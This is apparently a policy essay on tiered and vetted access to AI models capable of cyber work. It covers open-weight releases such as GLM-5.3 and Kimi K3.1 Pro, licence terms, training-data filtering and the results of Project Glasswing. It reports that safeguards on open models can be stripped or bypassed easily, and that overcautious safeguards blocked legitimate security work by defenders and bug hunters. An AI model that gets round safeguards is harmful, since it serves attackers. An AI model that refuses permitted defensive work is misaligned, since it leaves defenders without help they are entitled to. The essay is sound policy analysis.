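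Incumbents could still shape the conditions. A large security company might support a rule that every applicant must hold an expensive certificate, knowing its smaller rivals couldn't afford one. Pesticide manufacturers developed the paraquat course, though EPA had to approve it. AI developers could reasonably help write the training for their own models, but they and their biggest customers shouldn't decide who passes. Accepting several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does for testing firms, would also protect small applicants.

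#### Administrative load

The number of licensees alone shouldn't make operator licensing unworkable. EPA estimated that its 2017 changes would affect about 904,000 certified pesticide applicators, and that running the revised programmes would cost states and other authorities a total of $6.5 million more a year. An AI authority that licensed only testers, malware analysts and similar specialists would start with far fewer licensees, but it would need higher-paid staff, because judging a red team's record takes more expertise than marking a multiple-choice exam.

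The slow pace of rulemaking is a bigger problem. EPA's 2017 certification rule was its first major revision since 1978. States then had three years to submit new plans, EPA had up to two years to review them, and most states were expected to take two years to carry them out. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced its single level of approval with three after about six months. A statute that listed particular models or tasks would be out of date almost immediately, so Congress would do better to set the procedure in law and let the regulator revise the thresholds every few months. That would give the regulator considerable power, which is another reason to require published criteria and appeals.

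#### Conflicting national rules

A tester in Poland might use an American model to examine a German company's network. If all three countries required a permit, the tester could have to pass three exams for one job, and US export controls might still block the work.

Pesticide applicators already face a domestic version of this. EPA's *How to Get Certified as a Pesticide Applicator* says applicators must be certified in every state where they apply restricted products. But federal rules, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, let a state waive its own procedures and rely on a certificate from elsewhere. This works because EPA sets a minimum standard for every state. Amateur radio has an international version, in which many countries let visiting operators transmit for a short time on their home licences.

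No international body could currently fill EPA's role for AI. Countries that trust each other could recognise each other's exams and identity checks while keeping the right to refuse individuals on security grounds. Recognition would be harder to extend to a country whose government might force licence holders to hand over their access.

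## How tiered access works alongside downloadable models

A permit or contract restricts a capability only while people can't get it elsewhere. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that only verified users would get its most sensitive security functions, through a "trusted access" programme similar to American ones. Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted partners for two weeks and then released the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and share them. Z.ai had acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after releasing the weights (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Any vetting it continued could apply only to the copies it ran itself.

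### What a download removes

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can vet every user | The developer can check the first person to download it, but not anyone they share it with |
| Monitoring | The developer can scan requests and look for patterns | Nobody but the user sees the requests, unless a cloud company runs the copy |
| Updates | The developer can repair a safeguard for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but users can keep the old one |
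| Revocation | The developer can close the account | The developer can withdraw legal permission, but the copy still works |
| Material left out of training | Limits every user | Limits every user at first |

People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them. So the developer's choices about training data are the only part of a trusted access programme that remains useful in a private copy.

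A regulator also learns less from testing an open model. Toh and Jain point out that users compress a released model, merge it with other models, build it into agents and upload the results for others to change again. A regulator who tested the original and found it safe for public use would know little about these versions, and nobody has to test them before people use them.

The same properties make open models useful to honest people. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and no developer can change or withdraw it halfway through a project. A tester who has lost access to a hosted model because of a mistaken flag can still use an open one. These benefits come from the developer's lack of control over the model, so it is hard to restore that control without losing them.

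### Licence terms on the weights

Developers can attach conditions to weights they publish, and some licences treat users differently according to their size or purpose.

| Model | Size threshold | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 (2025) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release need a separate licence | A use policy that bans creating malware and bypassing safety measures, among other things |
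| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | None added to the standard MIT licence |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026) | Companies with over $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement to sell the model as a cloud service | Limits on resale |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | None | None beyond the standard terms of the Apache 2.0 open-source licence |

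Willison (2026) reproduces the K2 clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and the newsletter Interconnected describes the K3 clause. Alibaba's 2024 licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model also set a threshold, requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission.

These thresholds create tiers that are almost the reverse of an operator licence. They place the heaviest conditions on the largest companies, which are the easiest to identify and have the most to lose, while a criminal group with five members falls below every threshold in the table. The thresholds make sense for developers, who mainly want to stop rivals from profiting from their work, but they do nothing to keep exploit-writing capabilities from people who would misuse them.

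Meta's use policy covers the relevant conduct. If someone breaks it, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model. The agreement sends disputes to courts in California. But Meta can enforce these terms only if it learns of the breach. It might notice one in a public product, whereas it can't see what an attacker does on a private machine. Someone who got the weights from a stranger may never have agreed to the terms, which limits a claim in contract, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

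As with a trusted access contract, it is mainly up to the developer, not an attacker's victims, to enforce the licence. A site that distributes weights can take down unauthorised copies, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Prosecutors can charge an attacker under computer-crime law, whatever the licence allowed. Moonshot would also have to pursue most foreign users through foreign courts, and might do so only when there was money to recover.

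### Gated downloads

A developer can also check people before they download the weights. Meta's form for Llama 4 on Hugging Face asks for a name, date of birth, country and affiliation. This is closer to registration than vetting, because applicants supply the details themselves.

Meta tried stricter access control in 2023, when it offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights publicly online. The leak did limited harm because the model was weak by 2026 standards, but it showed that vetting recipients can't control who uses a model once its weights leak.

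A vetting mistake does much more harm when the applicant receives the model's weights. Anthropic can close the account of an attacker it wrongly approved, but an attacker who has the weights can give copies to everyone else. Honest recipients are also a risk, since a thief needs to break into only one recipient's systems to steal the weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the weights or having them stolen, independently of the others. The chance that the weights stay secure at all n organisations is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten organisations, 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred. Restricting downloads to approved organisations could therefore protect a model that a handful of national laboratories need to study, but not one meant for every qualified penetration tester.

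Toh and Jain suggest gated downloads for the upper part of their middle tier. This seems about right if a leak from that tier would be tolerable. Developers shouldn't rely on a gate where a single leak would be a disaster.

### Cloud hosts that check their customers

Many users of very large downloadable models will pay a cloud company instead of buying the hardware to run them, and that company is one more place to check people. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. In their 2025 comparison, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running a model needs about 20% more memory than the weights themselves, and priced a graphics processor with 141 gigabytes of memory at about $32,000. On those figures, K3 needs at least 14 processors, which would cost about $450,000 before servers and electricity.

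How much a cloud company can see of its customers' use of a model depends on the service it sells. If it runs K3 itself and charges for each request, it can vet customers, filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. If it only rents out machines, the customer installs the model, and the company may not know which model is running. A law could require identity checks in both cases, but only in the first can the company distinguish malware analysis from ransomware development without searching its customers' machines.

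Moonshot's K3 licence gives the company some influence over access to its open model, probably by accident. Interconnected calls the licence's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Each of those platforms needs an agreement with Moonshot, which could require the platform to vet customers who want to use the model to write exploits. The clause looks designed to bring in revenue, but it would let Moonshot tier access on the platforms where many people use the model.

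A government could pass a law extending a duty to tier access from developers to the companies that host open models. This would catch careless attackers and those without much money. Better-funded attackers could use a host in another country or buy the hardware, and smaller models don't need a host.

Running costs won't keep many criminals out either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and about $85 with either of two older Claude models of comparable skill. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though that model didn't get as far.

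### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data is the only measure in this group that doesn't depend on knowing who the user is. It is meant to stop the model from acquiring an ability that a refusal would only hide, so the limit is in the weights that everyone downloads.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. It removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

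The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 points). Someone who switched from K3 to K3.1 Pro would still get a far more capable hacking tool.

Outside testing doesn't make the filter look any stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. K3.1 Pro, the open model, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June only to vetted customers. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The filtering may have helped, since these tests can't show how well K3.1 Pro would have done without it, but it didn't keep the model below the level that Anthropic had chosen to restrict.

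The likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to somebody else's system. A model that can analyze a large program and fix its flaws already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Removing attack write-ups takes away examples, but a developer can't remove the underlying skill without making the model worse at coding, which is what most customers want it for. Marshall and colleagues argued that in biology the most dangerous knowledge is a tiny part of the field. Moonshot's result is therefore weak evidence against filtering in biology.

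Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a test that developers like to advertise, when it couldn't repair the model's safeguards after release. A regulator could reasonably ask every developer of open weights to report the same two scores, with and without filtering.

### How far behind open models are

How long a restricted tier stays useful depends largely on how soon an open model can do the same work. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding how long ago the best closed model reached the best open model's current score.

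| Source | What it measures | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or about three months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Average since January 2026 | Four months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | Six to seven months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | Four to seven months |
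| AISI | Cybersecurity | January–September 2025 | Six to ten months |

The first figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which a public Claude model had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. A gap measured just after a big open release will therefore look smaller than one measured just before the next.

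Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The most restricted models are often more capable than the public ones, so a three-month gap behind the best public model could mean a longer gap behind a model that only vetted customers can use.

The other overall figures, from the research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), are slightly higher. The choice of test can matter more than the date. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

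For the security programmes, the relevant figures are those for cyber. Barry's note for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* based its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it comes from fewer tests.

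Both estimates predate the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. If that model matches Mythos 5, a downloadable equivalent appeared about five months after the restricted model. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. But downloadable models have become more capable, and an attacker can now download roughly what only vetted operators could use in June.

### How much time a restricted tier buys

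Defenders have less time than the full gap, because they must spend some of it getting access and repairing what they find. In the illustration below, the 6.5-month gap is the middle of Epoch AI's October estimate, and the other two numbers are assumptions.

Suppose a developer gives a new model only to vetted defenders, and an equally capable open model appears 6.5 months later. The developer takes half a month to admit the defenders. They then need two months to find and fix the serious flaws in a piece of software and get the fixes to its users.

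6.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 4 months

The software is then repaired four months before attackers can download a model that would have found the same flaws. That lead disappears if any one of the numbers changes enough.

| Situation | Gap | Time to admit defenders | Time to repair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.5 months | 0.5 | 2 | 4 months |
| Gap at AISI's lower estimate | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 months |
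| Smaller gap | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | None |
| Slow repairs | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6 | None |
| Slow admission | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 | None |

A developer controls only the admission time. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access matches the starting case, and cutting it to one week would add about a week to the margin. Repair time varies much more. A browser maker can update most of its users within weeks, while a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before changing a control system. The water company's margin could be negative even with today's gap, which is a reason to admit the slowest defenders first rather than the most skilled.

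The two-month figure also leaves out the risk created when open-source projects publish the code for a fix before users receive it in an update, as they often do. Anyone can study the change to find the flaw. Lee (2026) tested this on Firefox for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser before the fixes had shipped. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each.

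Once a capable open model exists, then, a published fix helps attackers until users install it. In the illustration, this danger mostly affects flaws that defenders find after the 6.5 months end. Software projects can reduce it by publishing a fix and shipping the update at nearly the same time. A restricted tier can't do that for them, but it gives them some months to change how they work.

Theft could end the head start on the first day. The group that got into Mythos Preview through a supplier had access from the day it launched, and if the group had been hostile, repairs would have come too late.

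### Do open models make tiers pointless?

In the same 2024 Brookings essay, Tom Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator who opposes AI licensing, compared open models to pirate radio, which works well enough to serve a neighbourhood without a licence. He thought that freely available models would leave a huge hole in any licensing scheme. Open models may be even harder to police than pirate radio, because regulators can trace a pirate station by its signal, but a private copy of a model doesn't send one.

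Since the release of GLM-5.3, the objection applies to some tiers more than others. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

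These scores suggest that by August, restricting help with finding flaws kept very little from attackers, though restricting exploit writing still kept something from them. This difference roughly matches the line between Anthropic's lowest tier and the one above it. When an open model can do what a tier restricts, about as well and as cheaply, the developer should loosen that tier, because the vetting mostly inconveniences honest people. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked the work.

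Tiers can still be worth having above that point. The best hosted model stays several months ahead of the open models and improves as they do. Anthropic's reports of misuse on its own service show that some attackers prefer hosted models even when they could download one, perhaps because hosted models are better or need no setup. Monitoring catches some of these people. If a developer removed its safeguards because a weaker open model existed, it would give attackers a better model and lose its best chance of noticing them.

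*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues on Anthropic's behalf that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, and that models with similar abilities had arrived by September. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its account of the head start is more modest than it might have been, because it concedes that the period of exclusive access is over.

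Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered much. In early October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. By October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he had seen little sign of unusual damage.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. These events don't clearly support either side. Disclosures can rise because attackers are finding more flaws or because defenders are. Defenders had also had months to use Mythos by October, so the calm after GLM-5.3 doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had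 received such a model in April.

On balance, a tier can still be useful at first, but open models limit how long it stays useful, more so in some fields than in others.

### Do tiers need limits on open release?

If open releases end the head start, a government could try to delay or prevent them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

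Papadatos is right about the hospital, and the slow-repairs row of the illustration reflects the same point. Delangue's argument applies best to defenders whose engineers can put an open model to use quickly, as Hugging Face's did. Neither argument settles whether a limit on release would work, because that depends on who would obey it.

By Raschka's measure, an American ban on open releases would currently achieve nothing. On 3 December, the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, and the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States had banned every American open release, the gap would still have been 93 days. American companies and researchers would have lost models they could legally build on, while attackers could still have used Kimi, the better model. This would change if an American laboratory took the lead in open models,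 or if China adopted similar limits.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is easier to arrange than banning it, and two Chinese developers have already delayed releases briefly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after the hosted version, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) mentions only the promised date and gives no safety reason.

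In the illustration, a two-week delay adds half a month to the margin, as much time as the developer spends admitting defenders. The delay would add more for flaws that the open model itself finds, since its developer could report them to the affected software projects before anyone else had the weights. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel. Two weeks is too short to repair many of those, so a delay of two or three months would be far more useful. But a commercial developer might not accept a delay that long when a rival could publish first.

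Restricted access therefore doesn't require a ban on open models, but it gives governments a reason to seek modest limits, such as a longer delay for models that can write exploits and a test of the weights before release. Toh and Jain propose testing whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, with narrower access for models that fail. Few current models would be likely to pass, so applying the rule strictly would in practice ban the release of capable weights. Testing what a model can do without safeguards would be more realistic, because an attacker will eventually have that version.

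### The reported US exemption

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the American review framework would cover the best closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not open-source or open-weight models. The definition Axios reported also mentioned only closed models. The White House hasn't published the text, so it is unclear how the framework treats a model that starts as a hosted service and becomes downloadable later, as K3.1 Pro did.

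There are reasonable arguments for exempting open models. They were behind the best closed models, and reviewing them could have slowed American open-model developers, who already trailed their Chinese competitors. The framework is also voluntary, so including open models wouldn't have bound Moonshot or Z.ai. However, the developers most affected had little chance to comment. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview.

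The exemption has become harder to defend since August. In June a government directive took Mythos 5 offline. By November anyone could download a Moonshot model that performed about as well in AISI's tests. Officials couldn't have prevented that release, but they could stop treating open releases as less risky than closed ones.

A review would also be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to act before people can download the model. The government could keep the exemption for weaker open models and invite American developers to submit any whose cyber abilities pass the classified threshold for closed ones. The review could delay a release by up to 30 days, the order's existing limit.

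The US administration seems undecided about regulating open models. In August, Axios reported that it appeared to be considering ways to regulate them as they caught up with closed ones. By September, according to Mozilla, it had debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, welcomed that result, but there are other options between a ban and a complete exemption.

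## What restricted access has achieved and whom it leaves out

If open models catch up within months, the value of a restricted tier depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos before anyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch members, including Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 others. The programme began with about 50 members, though early news reports said about 40. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

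Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. There is no public figure for how much of the $100 million members have spent.

### What members found and fixed

In May, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number came from a survey of some members, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The extrapolation is shaky because members that had found many flaws may have been more likely to respond.

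The 129,000 also counts all flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies like Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling anyone. The part outsiders can't measure may well be more successful. When Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a public model, customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said this was because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

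Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches below come from a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
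| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share patched has doubled, but projects are still patching only about 100 of these flaws a month. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, although some will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes that need no patch.

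The main outside check comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen traced the difference between this count and Anthropic's total of 629 to their definitions. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a project has since released a patch, whether or not the project replied. The larger number seems the fairer measure of repairs. VulnCheck also found that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 entries marked as fixed, so Anthropic is finding flaws much faster than projects are closing them.

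Six outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of the findings for Anthropic, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. The firms look at the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The valid findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported or that the project doesn't think are worth fixing.

The projects' maintainers are less impressed. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Volunteers have to read every report marked urgent to find out which ones are.

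Much less is public about what OpenAI's programme has delivered. Its April goal was to enrol thousands of individuals, but even a full count of members wouldn't show what they had repaired.

### Was it the model or the restriction?

Most of these results are evidence of the model's abilities, not of the benefits of restricting access. Members would have found the same flaws if Anthropic had also sold Mythos to everyone else, and other defenders would have found more.

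Even the model's own contribution is hard to isolate. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks. Mythos was probably much better at the job, given the size of the jump, but Mozilla had also had practice by then, and nobody held the amount of scanning constant. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check.

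The benefit specific to restricting access is that it delays attackers. To see who gains from the delay, suppose a new model is ready in April and attackers will have an equally good one in August. Suppose also that every organisation needs five months from getting the model to installing its last repair. An organisation is exposed while it has unfinished repairs and attackers have such a model.

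| | Everyone gets the model in April | Selected defenders get it in April, everyone else in August |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation admitted early | Exposed for 5 months, April to September | Exposed for 1 month, August to September |
| Organisation not admitted early | Exposed for 5 months, April to September | Exposed for 5 months, August to January |

The restriction shortens the first organisation's exposure by four months. The second is still exposed for five months, but later in the year. An outsider gains if it runs software that a member has repaired, or if it uses the delay to improve its defences in other ways. Both are common, so actual outcomes are better than the table shows, but they depend heavily on which organisations are chosen as members.

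### Is there evidence that it prevented harm?

No direct public evidence shows that keeping Mythos from the public stopped an attack, but there is some evidence that restrictions withhold a real capability. In an Anthropic test of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 with Red Team Access, the same number as with no safeguards. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. But attackers may have had other models that could do those tasks.

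VulnCheck has tracked 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two of them. It concludes that the flaws aren't much use to attackers. That may be so, but the number could also be low because repairs arrived in time, or because restricted access kept attackers from finding the flaws themselves. The count also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on security benchmarks. If attacks rose or fell that summer, it would be hard to tell which company's decisions were responsible. Epoch AI studied a jump in published flaws at 21 large software organisations and was almost certain that easier discovery explained some of it, but thought there might be other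 causes.

When Anthropic launched a wider defence effort in October, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

### A comparison that would show it

A developer that could admit only some qualified organisations at once could test early access fairly by drawing lots for the order. It would divide those still waiting into two groups, giving one the best public model and the same technical help as the admitted organisations, and the other neither. After six months, outside testers who didn't know which organisations were in which group would try to break into all of their systems. If the admitted organisations and those given the public model and help did equally well, the help would have mattered more than the restricted model.

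This wouldn't measure the effect of making attackers wait, because a developer can't give the model to the attackers of some hospitals and withhold it from the attackers of others. Researchers could partly make up for this with GLM-5.3, a newly released open model. They could run it on the April versions of two similar sets of programs, one that Glasswing members had scanned and one that they hadn't, then check how many of the serious flaws it found in each set had been fixed on most users' machines by the day its weights came out in August.

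If 60% of the serious flaws in the scanned programs were fixed before attackers could download a tool that finds them, compared with 35% in the other programs, early access would have closed about a quarter of the serious flaws. This estimate would depend on how similar the two sets of programs were, and it wouldn't show how many of those flaws somebody would have exploited.

Anthropic has already published some of the information researchers would need. Its ledger lists a *hash* of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the details, which Anthropic publishes before revealing the details. Outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding, although the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. Researchers still lack information about the members' private software. An auditor could examine repair records for that software under a confidentiality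 agreement and publish only the totals.

### Small utilities and hospitals

Anthropic estimated in June that, for most of its members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 by this measure was sensible, since a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it, but almost no individual hospital or water company could meet that standard. Anthropic itself expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, and 200 members is at most 0.1% of that number.

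The June group did include members in power, water and healthcare, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Many of the new members supply software to others, and their access may help a small utility more than its own account would. A utility usually runs control software that another company wrote, so it can't repair a flaw even if Mythos finds one. The supplier has to issue a patch, and the utility then needs someone who can install it without interrupting the water supply.

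Price is a further obstacle, though probably not the main one. At launch, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125 per million written, once members had used their free credits. A job that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $3,125. Many small hospitals could pay that once, but they would find it harder to hire an engineer to act on the results or to pay for the model to monitor their networks all year. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want access schemes to include cheaper models.

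Government help has also shrunk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would normally take the lead in working out how such a model could help infrastructure operators, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration had made deep cuts to the agency's budget and staff and proposed more.

### Researchers, foreign organisations and rivals

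Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, and the same 50-task test suggests how much Anthropic withholds from them. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks at that level. This is partly intended, since Anthropic means to block attack techniques at that tier, but it also stops experienced bug hunters who want to prove that a flaw is serious.

The geographic spread of access is harder to quantify because Anthropic said how many countries its June expansion covered but not how many members each had. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that the first group consisted mostly of large American firms and points out that systems the whole internet depends on also exist elsewhere. OpenAI has proposed extending access to allied democracies over time. A hospital in a country that is neither allied nor hostile may wait longest, even though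 it runs much of the same software.

The launch list also included companies that compete with firms outside it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named members. Some members had used Mythos for several weeks before the April announcement. A smaller security company that Anthropic didn't pick couldn't apply for Mythos until October, when its larger rivals already had six months of experience with the model.

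No public estimate exists of the business this cost anyone. Anthropic admitted direct competitors, including the three largest American cloud companies, so it doesn't appear to have favoured one firm in each market. It would still be better if the choice didn't rest with a company that sells to the people it chooses. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the ideal place for this kind of work, and such a body could also decide who joins.

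### Three views of who should go first

Anthropic argues that a narrow first release can still benefit many people, because its first members maintain software that billions use. A small group is also easier to secure and supervise. OpenAI didn't want to pick defenders centrally, so it admitted many more people from the start. Broader access helps competent people whom no selection committee would think of, such as the maintainer of an obscure but important library, but it also creates more accounts to monitor.

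Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue that both companies concentrate too much on access. Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term "differential access" while working there, accept that restriction provides time, but say it also delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They think the time will be wasted unless somebody also supplies staff, money and tools that work in a real hospital. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that hospitals and utilities run all day and can't install every patch, so they need advice on which flaws matter and what else they can do when a patch has to wait.

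The disagreement is largely about whether protection reaches weak defenders without special effort. The IAPS argument seems the strongest of the three on this point, given how slowly hospitals and water companies can install patches. Anthropic itself warns, in the notes on its totals, that a released patch may not be widely installed. Still, a narrow release that started with suppliers was a reasonable use of the first few months, because suppliers have to write the patches before anyone can help a hospital install them.

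### Results, credits and engineers

Anthropic has since tried several ways to help organisations it doesn't admit directly. In August it began letting Claude Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to run Mythos inside products that hospitals and utilities already use.

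Giving organisations results instead of access is a good way to address the shortage of experts, and it needs much less vetting. But an organisation with no code of its own gains little from a code scanner. The results could also help attackers, because anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account and a list of its unrepaired flaws would be useful even without the exploits. The scanner therefore still needs some checks on who is scanning what.

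Anthropic has supported open-source security mostly with Claude credits rather than cash. In August it announced a $35 million fund, paid in credits, which brings its commitments to as much as $135 million in credits, compared with the $4 million in cash it gave at launch. The new fund focuses on patching and automating repairs, where the backlog is. But credits can't pay a volunteer to spend a weekend checking reports, and several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. More cash for maintainers would probably do more good than the same amount in credits.

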